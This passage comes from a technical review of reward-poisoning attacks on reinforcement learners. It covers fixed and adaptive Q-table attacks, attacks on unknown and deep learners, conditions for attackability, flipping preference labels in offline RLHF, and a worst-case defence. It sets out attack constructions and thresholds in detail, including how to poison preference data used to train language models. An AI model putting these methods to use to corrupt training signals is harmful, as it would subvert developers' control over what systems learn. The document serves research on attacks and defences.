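Neither term on the right has moved by more than Δ/(1 + γ), and γ multiplies the second. The reward therefore changes by at most (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ, which is within the bound. The attacker has shifted the two sides of each gap by a total of 2Δ/(1 + γ), which is enough if

Δ > Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap to reverse

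On the chain, Δ3 is 0.132. With Δ = 0.2, the construction changes the reward for walking into the wall from −0.1 to about 0.035 and sets the reward for moving right from the leftmost state to −0.3. The learner's Q-values in that state then converge to 0.352 for left and 0.280 for right.

Δ3 is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ2, a ratio of 19 on the chain. In the reservoir, where the discount factor is 0.8, the ratio is 9 and Δ3 is about 31.8. The overflow attack works there just above 17.66, so Δ3 is nearly twice as large as necessary. An attack on the chain can also succeed below Δ3, though Zhang and colleagues do not calculate the threshold. If the attacker raises the reward for hitting the wall by Δ and lowers every reward on the way to the goal by Δ, staying at the wall for ever is worth 10Δ − 1 and leaving is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ. Staying is better once Δ exceeds about 0.103.

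Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, call Δ3 "the critical threshold", and their formula implies that no attack works below it. Zhang also co-wrote that paper, but the 2020 paper describes Δ3 as sufficient but not necessary, and the reservoir and the chain both support this. In the appendix to the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues credit Huang and Zhu's optimisation with finding the fixed attack that needs the smallest Δ.

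### The Fast Adaptive Attack

A fixed attack above Δ3 eventually installs the target policy, but the learner has to visit the target states first, and on the chain this can take a long time. The learner starts next to the goal, and under the target policy it moves right, away from the one state where the attacker wants something unusual. With ε = 0.1, a learner that already prefers to move right goes left on only one step in twenty. The equations in Zhang and colleagues' appendix imply that it needs an average of 8,040 steps to reach the wall for the first time. The average is 420 on a chain of four states and about 153,000 on a chain of six.

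The Fast Adaptive Attack leads the learner to the wall instead. Its basic tool is a greedy change to the reward, just large enough to give the learner the preference the attacker wants at that moment. If the learner takes an action the attacker wants, the attacker raises the reward until the action's new Q-value is slightly above those of all the unwanted actions. If the learner takes an unwanted action, the attacker lowers the reward until the action's new Q-value is below that of the best wanted action. If the ordinary update would already produce the wanted preference, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged. With two actions and no random exploration, one visit to a state is enough to establish the wanted preference there.

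The attacker ranks its target states by their distance from the start, measured as the shortest expected travel time for a learner that still explores at random. It then deals with them in turn, beginning with the farthest:

1. It works out the quickest route to the current target state and uses greedy changes to make the learner follow it.
2. When the learner arrives, the attacker uses greedy changes to make it prefer an acceptable action there.
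3. It moves on to the next target state and plans a new route, but leaves the learner's preferences in the finished states as they are.

On the chain, the attacker first makes the learner walk left to the wall and prefer left there. It then restores the preference for moving right in the second state from the left, then in the third, and so on. The opposite order would fail or take very long, because a learner that already prefers to move right in the second state can get past it to the wall only by random exploration. Starting with the farthest state avoids this, since a finished state is not on the shortest route to a state nearer the start.

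The greedy change has to be large enough to work in a single update. An update passes on only a fraction α of any change in the reward, so shifting a Q-value requires a reward change 1/α times as large as the shift. Suppose a learner on the chain has the correct Q-values and moves right from the leftmost state. To push that action's Q-value below the alternative's, the attacker must lower the reward by 0.154 if α = 0.9, and by 1.39 if α = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues write Δ4 for the bound above which the attacker can always make the greedy change in full. They have no formula for Δ4, but in simulations on the chain it was about 1, ten times the penalty for a move.

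### How the two attacks scale

If the attacker has k target states and Δ exceeds Δ4, the expected loss is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) × (|A|/ε)^k × D

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode and D is the longest travel time between any two states by the quickest route. The first term covers the episodes in which the learner has not yet learned the route. The second covers the travelling itself, including the repeated visits it may take to fix an action.

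The exponent k arises because the learner may have to pass through target states that the attacker has already finished. In each of these states, the learner's highest-valued action is the one the attacker has fixed there, which may lead in the wrong direction. The learner then takes the right action only by chance, with probability ε/|A|, so each finished state can multiply the travel time by up to |A|/ε. The proof does not use the farthest-first order, which in practice keeps most finished states out of the learner's way.

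In a grid, D grows at most with the square of the number of states, so the bound is polynomial in the number of states as long as k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. With many target states, the factor (|A|/ε)^k dominates and the bound becomes exponential. This happens on the chain, where every state except the goal is a target. For five states and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds 350,000 steps, but the attack took about 30 in the simulations.

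For the fixed attack, Zhang and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most proportional to L⁵, where L is the covering time, roughly how long the learner takes to try every action in every state. For a learner that explores at random, L can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does on the chain. From this they conclude that non-adaptive attacks need exponential time. But an upper bound cannot establish that an attack is slow, and they do not prove a lower bound. The covering time on the chain and the simulations are good evidence for their conclusion in environments where the learner rarely visits some of the target states. There is no reason to expect exponential delays where the learner ordinarily visits every state, as it largely does in the reservoir.

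### Attacking as a control problem

Neither of these attacks is necessarily the best one for a given Δ. To look for better ones, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacker as a second reinforcement learner with its own MDP. The state of this MDP contains everything the attacker sees, namely the learner's state and action, the next state, the true reward and the entire Q-table. The attacker's action is δ. The Q-learning formula then determines the new table, and the randomness comes from the learner's exploration and the environment. The probabilities of the attacker's next state therefore depend only on its current state and δ, as an MDP requires. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin later included a Q-learner's table in the state of a control problem for a player in a game.

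The number of off-target steps is a poor guide for an attacker that learns by trial and error, because it does not change until every target state is right. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a loss that reflects partial progress. In each target state, they take the highest Q-value of any unacceptable action, subtract the highest of any acceptable one and add a small margin. They then add up the positive results. This loss falls whenever the attacker narrows a gap, even if the learner still prefers an unacceptable action.

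They minimise it with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range. The attacker trains for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and they keep the version that performs best in regular tests. The attacker can practise for these five million steps on copies of the learner only because it knows the environment and the learning rule. The attack times below do not include this practice.

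The same formulation works for other learners if the attacker can see everything that determines their next update. In one experiment the learner is a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table. It has already learned to balance a pole on a cart for the maximum of 200 steps, and the attacker tries to make it perform as badly as possible while it continues to train. Zhang and colleagues freeze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's state small. The attack that TD3 found ruined the learner's performance much faster than simply subtracting 1.1 from every reward.

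### What the simulations found

In the main experiments, the learner starts with a table of zeros and uses γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.9. On the five-state chain, Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps. The fixed attack built from the Δ3 formula, with Δ = 0.2, left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 steps, close to the 8,040 steps that a learner moving right takes to reach the wall by chance. The Fast Adaptive Attack, with Δ = 1, left it off target for 30.4 steps.

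The adaptive attacker's budget was five times as large, so these two figures do not isolate the benefit of adapting. A better comparison gives both kinds of attacker the same Δ and uses TD3 to optimise each. As Δ rose from 0.1 to 1, the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly and remained slow. The best adaptive attack, which TD3 developed from the Fast Adaptive Attack, needed 13 steps at Δ = 1. But at Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. An attacker who can make only small changes gains little from watching the Q-table, because it cannot reverse a preference in one visit.

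Zhang and colleagues count even the attacks at Δ = 0.1 as feasible, because the loss stayed far below 100,000 steps. None of these attacks would be feasible over an infinite run. If the learner keeps preferring the wall, the value of staying there cannot settle above 0, since the attacker can at best cancel the penalty of 0.1 per move. Walking to the goal is worth at least 0.041, even if the attacker subtracts 0.1 from every reward on the way. A learner that keeps trying both actions would eventually discover that walking to the goal is better, whether or not the attacker adapts. The simulations may have been too short to show this, because a learner that prefers to move right seldom gets back to the wall.

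To measure how the attacks scale, Zhang and colleagues gave every attacker Δ = 2 and used chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states. The loss of the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with chain length, while the loss of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the difference in speed, but it comes from only one kind of environment, in which the target policy leads away from a target state.

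Without the hand-made attack as a starting point, TD3 did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests, two on chains and two on a 10×10 grid. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3's random exploration rarely led the learner to the remote target states, so TD3 never learned what to do there.

On the grid, the target states form a path, and a learner that enters at the beginning follows the target actions from one state to the next. The Fast Adaptive Attack goes first to the farthest target state, the top-left corner. For one target policy, the path begins in that corner, and TD3 could hardly improve on the attack. For the other, the corner is in the middle of the path, and the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 steps, while the version that TD3 improved took about 500.

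The theorems on Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 require step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, which rules out the constant step size of 0.9. This is harmless for a fixed falsification on the chain, because only the learner's exploration is random there and the table converges anyway. But with a step size of 0.9, a single false reward for an action can replace nine tenths of the learner's estimate for that action. The step size of a learner that satisfies the theorems shrinks over time, so an attacker who arrives late would need much larger changes or many more visits. The figures of 13 and 30 steps therefore describe a learner that is unusually easy to redirect.

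### Speed and the final policy

Zhang and colleagues write that Huang and Zhu's restriction to fixed falsifications "severely harms attack efficiency". Their case is convincing for an attacker who needs quick results in an environment like the chain. But Huang and Zhu studied which policy the learner ends up with, not how soon it gets there. A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), likewise describes their subject as the algorithm's "limiting behavior". Huang and Zhu's learner updates its whole table at every step, so it never has to travel to a state to learn about it, and the delay that the Fast Adaptive Attack removes does not arise.

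Zhang and colleagues also say their paper subsumes Huang and Zhu's results. This is true of the robust region, which they extend to every possible attack, but not of the conditions for success. Huang and Zhu's inequalities give the exact conditions under which a fixed falsification works, while Δ3 can greatly overstate the change needed. Huang and Zhu also cover an attacker who can falsify costs in only some states, which the 2020 paper does not.

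The fixed attack also looks slow partly because the measure counts the learner's preferences in states it hardly ever visits. During most of the 9,430 steps on the chain, the learner was probably near the goal and moving right, as the attacker wanted, and its only mistake was a preference at a wall it had not reached. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the learner to follow the target policy only in states that the policy visits. A policy that starts next to the goal and moves right never visits the wall, so under this criterion the attacker on the chain would have nothing to do.

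They also require the total amount of falsification to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The attacker must therefore leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged and penalise only departures from them, which become rare once the learner has adopted the policy. If the attacker on the chain did want the learner to stay at the wall, it would have to lower the reward for leaving by more than 1.39, because staying there at the true reward of −0.1 per move is worth −1. An attacker willing to falsify rewards for ever needs a change of only 0.103.

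An adaptive attacker also gives up the consistency that Huang and Zhu valued, because the reward for the same move on the chain depends on what the learner has learned. It has to keep watching the learner's Q-table, which an attacker with a fixed table of false rewards doesn't need to see.

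## Attacks on unknown learners, deep networks and large state spaces

Huang and Zhu left open what a peer attacker, who does not know in advance how the environment works, could achieve. Later studies examine this case, and some replace the small Q-table with a neural network or a formula that covers many states. An attacker who starts with almost no knowledge can still install a policy if it can report rewards of any size. If the false rewards have to look legitimate, even an attacker who knows everything cannot install some policies.

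### Exploring first, then attacking

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. The attacker faces a long sequence of learners that take turns in the same environment for T steps each, such as virtual assistants that adapt to similar users. It tries to minimize a penalty averaged over all steps and all learners. The penalty at each step is the size of the change it makes to the reward, plus a fixed amount λ if the learner departs from the target policy.

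Rakhsha and co-authors use as their benchmark an attack they published in 2020 for a fully informed attacker. This attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. It lowers the reward for any other action by the amount the learner would gain by taking that action once and then returning to the target policy, plus a safety margin. As the learner departs from the target policy less often, the average change to the rewards shrinks towards zero.

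To calculate these penalties, an attacker needs the rewards and transition probabilities. The uninformed attacker gets them by making the first few learners explore. It replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. All actions are then equally good, but a learner can only find this out by trying them. If it rarely tried an action, it would not notice if that action gave slightly more reward than the others. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that a reliable learner therefore tries every action in every state many times. Halving the learner's maximum error quadruples the guaranteed number of trials, so a more precise learner gives the attacker more data.

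After each learner, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with what it has observed. Once those environments are similar enough, it chooses penalties that would work in all of them and applies these to every remaining learner.

Rakhsha and colleagues describe the result as "near-matching" the informed attack. They prove that, with high probability, the average cost is at most

(k/L) × C + (D + λ + m) × (the share of steps on which a learner may still choose badly)

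Here L is the number of learners, k is the most learners that exploration can use up, C is the highest cost per step during exploration, and D is the largest penalty in the informed attack. Removing the first term and m gives the bound for the informed attack. The attacker chooses m in advance, and halving it roughly quadruples the observations needed. Because k grows only with the logarithm of L, the first term shrinks as the sequence of learners gets longer. If exploration used up 200 of 10,000 learners, it would add 2 per cent of C to the average.

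The theorem therefore compares two upper bounds, and the actual costs in a given environment may differ by more than the bounds do. It also averages over many learners. The exploring learners receive only coin tosses as rewards and have no reason to adopt the target policy, so an attacker with a single learner would have none left to steer toward that policy.

The theorem's conditions are also strict. Every policy must have some chance of visiting every state, which rules out Zhang and co-authors' chain. In an environment with 100 states and ten actions, each learner must end up within about 0.0035 of the best possible value, with less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of failure. Few learners in large environments have such a guarantee.

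### When false rewards must stay in a legal range

Many reward signals have a fixed range, such as 0 or 1 for a click, or one to five stars for a customer's rating. An operator can discard anything outside the range without knowing who might attack or why. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this can restrict an attacker. Their learner plays T episodes of H steps each, and every reward, true or falsified, must lie between 0 and 1. Their attacker, like the informed attacker above, leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged so that its total cost does not grow in proportion to T.

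Their counterexample has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, while switching gives 1 in either state. Each episode lasts two steps, and the attacker wants the learner to always stay. A learner that stays in state 1 for both steps gets 0.5. If it switches to state 2 instead, the attacker can at worst report a reward of 0 for the switch. The learner then gets 0.6 by staying in state 2, as the attacker wants. Since 0.6 is more than 0.5, the learner still prefers to switch, and the attack fails.

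Without the legal range, the attacker could report −0.2 for switching, which would reduce the total to 0.4. The penalty for an unwanted action has to outweigh everything the learner could gain from it later, but a legal penalty can remove at most the reward of the current step. The attacker's shortfall grows in longer episodes. If the episodes in this example lasted five steps, staying in state 1 would earn 1.25 and switching once would earn at least 2.4, so the shortfall would rise from 0.1 to 1.15. With only one step per episode, there is no later gain, and reporting 0 for every unwanted action is enough as long as the target action has a positive reward.

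The theorem by Rangi and colleagues shows only that reward falsification with bounded rewards fails for some combinations of environment and target policy, although they list the attack as "infeasible". In the same two-state environment, an attacker could make the learner leave state 1 and then stay in state 2, even though always switching would earn it more. If the attacker reports a reward of 0 for every unwanted action, this policy earns 1.6 from state 1 and 1.2 from state 2, and any departure from it earns at most 1. The failure also depends on the rule about target actions. An attacker willing to keep altering rewards indefinitely could make staying in state 1 better than switching by raising each reward for staying there by slightly more than 0.05.

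An attacker limited to the legal range of rewards can still succeed if it also controls which actions the machine carries out. Whenever the learner chooses an unwanted action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the example, a learner that tries to switch remains in state 1, receives 0 and can then earn only 0.25 by staying. This works for any target policy whose actions have positive average rewards. The attacker does not need to know the environment, but it needs far more access than one that can only falsify rewards.

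For unbounded rewards, Rangi and colleagues give an attack that falsifies only rewards, needs no separate exploration phase and works on a single learner. The attacker estimates a range for each average reward, then sets the penalty for an unwanted action by assuming the worst case, in which the target policy would earn the lowest possible reward on all remaining steps and the unwanted action would lead to the highest. The attacker therefore doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities. If the learner's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so does the total falsification.

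The total doesn't show how extreme the individual false rewards are. Suppose average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each episode has ten steps. Early in training, the formula gives a false reward of −19 or less for an unwanted action on the first step. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker has a higher total because it explores first, but it can then use smaller penalties. An operator who checks individual rewards would notice Rangi and colleagues' attack sooner than one who checks only the average.

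### Making a deep learner perform badly

All these guarantees depend on the number of states or on what theorists can prove about the learner, so they help little with deep reinforcement learning. A simulated robot can be in infinitely many states, and nobody can predict how fast its neural network will learn. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) therefore gives its attacker the easier goal of keeping the learner from finding a good policy, rather than installing a particular one. The attacker does not know the learning algorithm or the dynamics of the environment, and has too little memory and computing power to learn them during training.

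A simple attack is to change the reward by the same amount at random moments. If all episodes have the same length, this has the same average effect on every policy and does not change which one is best, just as a uniform rise in costs does not change the policy that Huang and Zhu's reservoir controller learns. Xu and colleagues instead made the penalty depend on the action. In one version, the attacker picked an arbitrary policy and penalised the learner for acting as that policy would. In a maze with only one way out, penalising an arbitrary direction at each junction will probably block the route somewhere. In an open field the learner can walk around the obstacle, so the other version penalised every action that differed from the choice of a randomly generated policy. This pushed the learner towards wandering at random.

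Neither version requires the attacker to know which actions are good. Both require less falsification as the learner starts to avoid the penalised actions. Xu and colleagues checked this on a task in which a car must climb a hill, and found that the learners rarely took penalised actions after the first few rounds of training.

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks in eight standard simulations. Four were tasks with a small set of actions, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and in the other four the learner controlled a simulated body that had to run, hop, walk or swim. The learners used six algorithms that were standard at the time, including two variants of the deep Q-network (DQN) and four methods for continuous actions, among them proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The attacker could alter between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the training steps (5,000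 to 200,000 steps in a run of a million). They repeated each experiment ten times and scored the learner by the best policy it had at any point in training, so a late collapse alone would not count as a successful attack.

In most cases, the random changes barely affected the learner's performance, while the action-dependent penalties usually made it much worse. Which version worked better varied. Penalising one arbitrary policy did far more damage to a running robot trained with DDPG, another of the continuous methods, while pushing the learner towards random behaviour did more damage in the hill-climbing task with a DQN variant. In a few cases both versions failed, for example with one of the DQN variants in the spacecraft simulation. Xu and colleagues suspect that this learner did not learn efficiently under false rewards, as they had assumed it would.

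The attacks altered only a small share of steps, and the total change in an episode had to stay below the difference between the best and worst policies' total rewards. But each altered reward could change by more than the difference between those policies' average rewards per step, so a check on individual rewards might catch the attacks. The results do not extend Zhang and co-authors' thresholds to deep networks, because those thresholds concern installing a chosen target policy, which Xu and colleagues say their method cannot do.

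### Which environments can be attacked?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) ask when an attacker cannot make a learner adopt a target policy in a linear MDP. There, a list of numbers called features describes each action in each state, and rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. The number of features can be small even when the number of states is enormous. An ordinary table is the special case in which each action in each state has its own feature.

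Shared features restrict an attacker, because a learner that relies on them also applies a false reward for one action to similar actions. Suppose a shop's program can charge 10, 15 or 20 and assumes that profit changes in a straight line with price. False profits can make it prefer 10 or 20 but not 15, because a straight line is never higher in the middle than at both ends. An attacker who wants the program to charge 15 can at best make all three prices look equally good.

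The general condition depends on how large a lead false reward weights can give the target action over its closest rival. Each set of weights is judged by its smallest lead across all the steps and states that the target policy visits. The weights must leave the rewards for target actions in those states unchanged and must not exceed a fixed size. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the largest achievable value of this smallest lead ε\* and prove that an attack whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes exists exactly when ε\* is positive. Finding ε\* is again a convex problem. In the shop, ε\* is 0 for the middle price.

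In Rangi and colleagues' two-state example, ε\* is −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. This figure depends on two details. First, the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The limit on the size of the weights alone would let the attacker report −1 for switching and succeed easily. Second, some episodes must start in state 2. If they all started in state 1, the target policy would never visit state 2, so the attacker could also falsify the reward for staying there. Switching would then earn nothing on either step, and the attack would succeed. Rangi and colleagues' attacker cannot do this, because it cannot falsify the reward for a target action in any state, visited or not.

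A negative or zero ε\* does not protect every learner. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable only if an attack exists against every no-regret learner, so a single learner that withstands attack makes it "intrinsically robust". The learner in their proof is LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that estimates the feature weights and favours actions whose value is still uncertain. A pricing program that kept a separate estimate for each price would not have this protection, because an attacker could report poor profits at 10 and 20.

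They also describe an attack for an attacker who must first estimate the environment. Its cost grows roughly with T to the power of 3/4, where T is the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes raise the cost about 32 times. This guarantee requires several further assumptions about the data and the learner. If the attacker's calculation finds no suitable penalties, a different attack might still work.

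To test the condition on tasks that are not linear, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features for four simulated tasks. The attacker wanted a robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, a pendulum to stay at a right angle, and a learner crossing a frozen lake to miss its goal. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features with a positive ε\* and 100 without, and attacked a learner on each set for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the falsification slowed over time and whether the learner showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

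| Task | ε\* positive: falsification slowed | ε\* positive: attacker got the behaviour | ε\* zero or negative: falsification did not slow | ε\* zero or negative: attacker did not get the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Running robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The condition predicted successful attacks very well and failed ones slightly less well. In the hill-climbing task, the attacker got the behaviour it wanted in 12 per cent of the cases predicted to be robust. Some criteria for success were loose, since the robot only had to move backwards on average and the car only had to be on the wrong side on average. The attacker also used the method derived from the condition. That method has no valid solution when ε\* is not positive, so its failure is weak evidence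 that other attacks would have failed too.

A bigger difficulty is that each task appears in both the attackable and the robust halves of the table. The feature-finding network gives different results from run to run, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped it early and adjusted its settings until they had enough examples of each kind. The same running robot is attackable with one set of features and robust with another, so ε\* describes a learned representation of the task. They acknowledge that ε\* may guarantee nothing about the original environment, although they say in their conclusion that it accurately predicts attacks there.

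Estimates of ε\* close to zero are also fragile. In artificial environments with 20 states and ten features, the largest errors added to the reward weights left the label unchanged in at least 98 per cent of clear cases, but in only 60 per cent of cases where ε\* was between −0.1 and 0.1. Even small errors in the features often reversed the label.

### Falsified human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training signal comes from people who compare two responses and choose the better one. In the offline version, developers collect all the comparisons before training on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such comparisons without calculating a separate reward. An attacker can reverse some of the recorded choices instead, since there is no reward number to change.

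In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse an attacker who knows the whole dataset and wants to install a target policy by reversing as few of the recorded preferences as possible. The attacker cannot add comparisons. The model is log-linear: it scores each response with a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights.

Their main result is that reversing a choice has the same effect on the training signal whatever the model has learned so far. In DPO, each comparison pushes the weights towards the recorded choice, with a strength proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. If that probability is 0.3, the push has strength 0.3. Reversing the label makes the comparison push the other way with strength 0.7, so the total change is 1. The total is always 1 because the two strengths are the probabilities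 the model gives to the two choices. The exact change is a fixed vector, equal to β (a setting of the training method) times the difference between the two responses' features.

An attacker can therefore plan everything before training begins. At the target policy, the honest data pull the weights away, and the attacker needs a set of reversals that cancels this pull. If the pull were a single number, 5, and the available reversals could cancel 2, 3 and 4, the attacker would choose the first two. With many features, the reversals have to cancel the pull in every direction at once. Deciding whether any set does so is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and such a set may not exist. Yang and colleagues assume that one does. They also prove that approximate cancellation is enough to bring the trained policy close to the target.

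Each reversal can cancel a pull of at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

(the length of the pull) / (2β)

reversals to cancel it exactly. With β = 0.1 and a pull of length 20, that is 100. The pull is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons would roughly double this minimum. An attacker would thus need to control a certain share of the labels, and a fixed number would not be enough as the dataset grew.

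Yang and colleagues developed two methods to search for suitable reversals, one based on lattice algorithms and one that picks reversals step by step. They tested both on artificial data and on vectors computed from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and found that success depended strongly on the geometry of these vectors. The step-by-step method, for instance, worked much better when they overlapped less.

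The preferences in that dataset came from people, but the researchers chose which ones to reverse, with access to every label. A dishonest user of a real system controls only their own choices and cannot see the rest of the data, so these tests do not show what such users could achieve. The proof does not apply directly to a full language model, because the model's features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a reversal then generally depends on the model's current state, so an attacker could no longer add up the effects in advance.

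## Banihashem and co-authors: choosing a policy when rewards may be falsified

A learner can still infer something about the true rewards from false ones if the attacker has changed them as little as possible. Such an attacker changes the rewards only until its target policy beats the alternatives by the margin it wants, so the closest alternatives end up behind by exactly that margin. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this pattern to work out which true rewards are possible. Their learner then adopts the policy with the best worst-case result across those possibilities. Earlier research had concentrated on attacks, and the 2021 survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* found very few studies of defences.

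### What the learner assumes

The learner works offline. It receives a complete table of rewards, knows the transition probabilities, and cannot collect any rewards itself. A policy's score is its expected discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step. The attacker knows the true table R and chooses the false table R̂ that solves

minimise the distance between R̂ and R, subject to

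score of the target policy under R̂ ≥ score of every other deterministic policy under R̂ + ε

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and ε is the margin. Nothing limits the size of the changes.

The learner sees only R̂. It can identify the target policy at once, because that is the policy that looks best. What it doesn't know is how good the policy really is, so it solves

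maximise, over all policies, the lowest score the policy could have under any R that the attacker would have turned into R̂

### An example with three prices

Suppose a pricing program has one state and three prices, and an attacker wants the low price to appear to earn at least 1 more than either of the others. The high price's true reward is 5 more than the low price's, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 6. The smallest change raises the low price's reward by 3 and lowers the high price's by 3, since 3² + 3² is less than 6².

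| | High price | Middle price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True daily profit | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Reported daily profit | 6 | 2 | 7 |

An undefended program charges the low price and earns 4. A defended program assumes a margin of 1, and the high price's reported profit is exactly 1 below the low price's. If there was an attack, the attacker lowered the high price's profit and raised the low price's by the same unknown amount x, so the true profits are 6 + x for the high price and 7 − x for the low price. The attacker would have had no reason to change the middle price's profit, because it is too far behind.

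If the program charges the high price with probability p and the low price with probability q, and never charges the middle price, it earns on average

6p + 7q + (p − q)x

If q is larger than p, a large enough x can make the program's expected earnings arbitrarily low. Otherwise the worst case is x = 0, and the best choice is p = q = ½, which guarantees 6.5. In this example x is 3, so the program earns (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. Always charging the high price would have earned 9, but it guarantees only 6.

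Banihashem and colleagues prove that the same rule holds whenever actions do not affect the next state. In each state, the learner picks at random, with equal probabilities, between the action that looks best and all those exactly the margin behind it. (With several states, the gap in rewards that corresponds to the margin depends on how often the learner visits the state.)

In the first version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) also compared the defence with following the attacker's policy. In the example, the low price earns 5 less than the best price, and the defence earns 2.5 less. They show that when actions do not affect the next state, the defence cuts the loss to about half that of the attacker's policy, plus a term that grows with the margin and the number of states. No defence can guarantee a smaller fraction. When actions do affect the next state, the defence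 can do worse than the attacker's policy under some of the possible true rewards.

### More than one state

In a larger environment, a different action in one state also changes how often the learner visits the others. Let ψ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The policy's score is then the sum of all rewards weighted by ψ. To make the target policy beat a policy that departs from it in one state, the cheapest method is to change each reward in proportion to the difference between the two policies' ψ. The possible true rewards are therefore

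R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) × [ψ of the policy that departs from the target by taking a in s − ψ of the target policy]

where the sum covers the departures that are exactly ε behind, and each α can be any number from 0 upwards. In the pricing example there is one such departure, the high price, and its α is x.

A policy is safe if its own ψ, multiplied entry by entry with each bracket and added up, never gives a negative number. Otherwise some large α would make its true score arbitrarily low. The learner picks the safe policy with the highest reported score, which is a linear program that standard software solves quickly. The result is a guarantee that the learner can compute from the false table alone:

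true score of the chosen policy ≥ its reported score

No other policy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. The proof requires every policy to visit every state at least occasionally, because an attacker cannot create a margin in a state that the target policy never visits.

Banihashem and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four states, where each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The reward per step is −2.5 in the leftmost state, 0.5 in the two middle states and −0.5 in the rightmost. The best policy stays in the middle, but the attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere and end up in the rightmost state. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker raises the reported reward for moving right in the rightmost state from −0.5 to 0.19 and lowers the one for moving left from the third state from 0.5 to 0.07. Under the defence, the learner moves right in three of the states,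 as the attacker wants, but moves left from the third state with probability 0.94.

| Policy | True score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

### When the margin is unknown

A real learner would not know the attacker's margin, so it sets an upper limit ε_D on what the margin might be. If the rewards are false and the limit is high enough, the smallest gap between the target policy and any single departure from it must equal the margin, so the learner can work out the margin from the table. It then chooses the same policy, with the same guarantee, as if it had known the margin.

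If the limit is below the attacker's margin, no action looks suspicious and the learner adopts the target policy. A very high limit avoids this but causes false alarms. Suppose no one has falsified the rewards, and the best price earns 7 and the next best 3. A learner with a limit of 5 would choose between them at random and earn 5 on average, while a learner with a limit of 1 would keep earning 7. The learner cannot tell from the table whether an attack took place.

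### The experiments

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence in two simulated tasks, with attack margins and limits from 0.1 to 0.9. In a navigation task with nine states, the attacker's target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. In a grid with 18 states, where the attacker wanted the learner to walk through squares with a penalty of 10, the target policy scored −1.75 and the best policy −0.70. In both tasks the defence scored well above the target policy whenever the limit was at least as large as the margin.

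They also added random noise to the rewards, either before the attacker saw them or after it had changed them. The defence still beat the target policy on average over 100 runs, but noise added after the attack weakened the defence more. The defence looks for actions that trail by the margin, to within 0.0001, and noise can push them outside that tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but made the results worse without noise, because the defence then flagged actions that the attacker had not touched. This weakness matters in practice because most learners have to estimate rewards from samples.

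Size was less of a problem, as the defence took 1.8 seconds on a laptop for a chain of 100 states. But in every test, the attacker minimised its changes exactly as the learner assumed, and the learner knew the transition probabilities. The tests therefore confirm the theory but do not show how well the defence works against other attackers.

### Attackers who break the assumption

An attacker can most easily get around the defence by using a larger margin. If the pricing program's limit is 1, the attacker can aim for a margin of 1.2 by changing each of the two profits by 3.1 instead of 3. The reported profits are then 5.9 for the high price and 7.1 for the low one, so the program doesn't detect the change, chooses the low price and earns 4. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave to later work the question of how the attacker's choice of margin and the defender's choice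 of limit affect each other.

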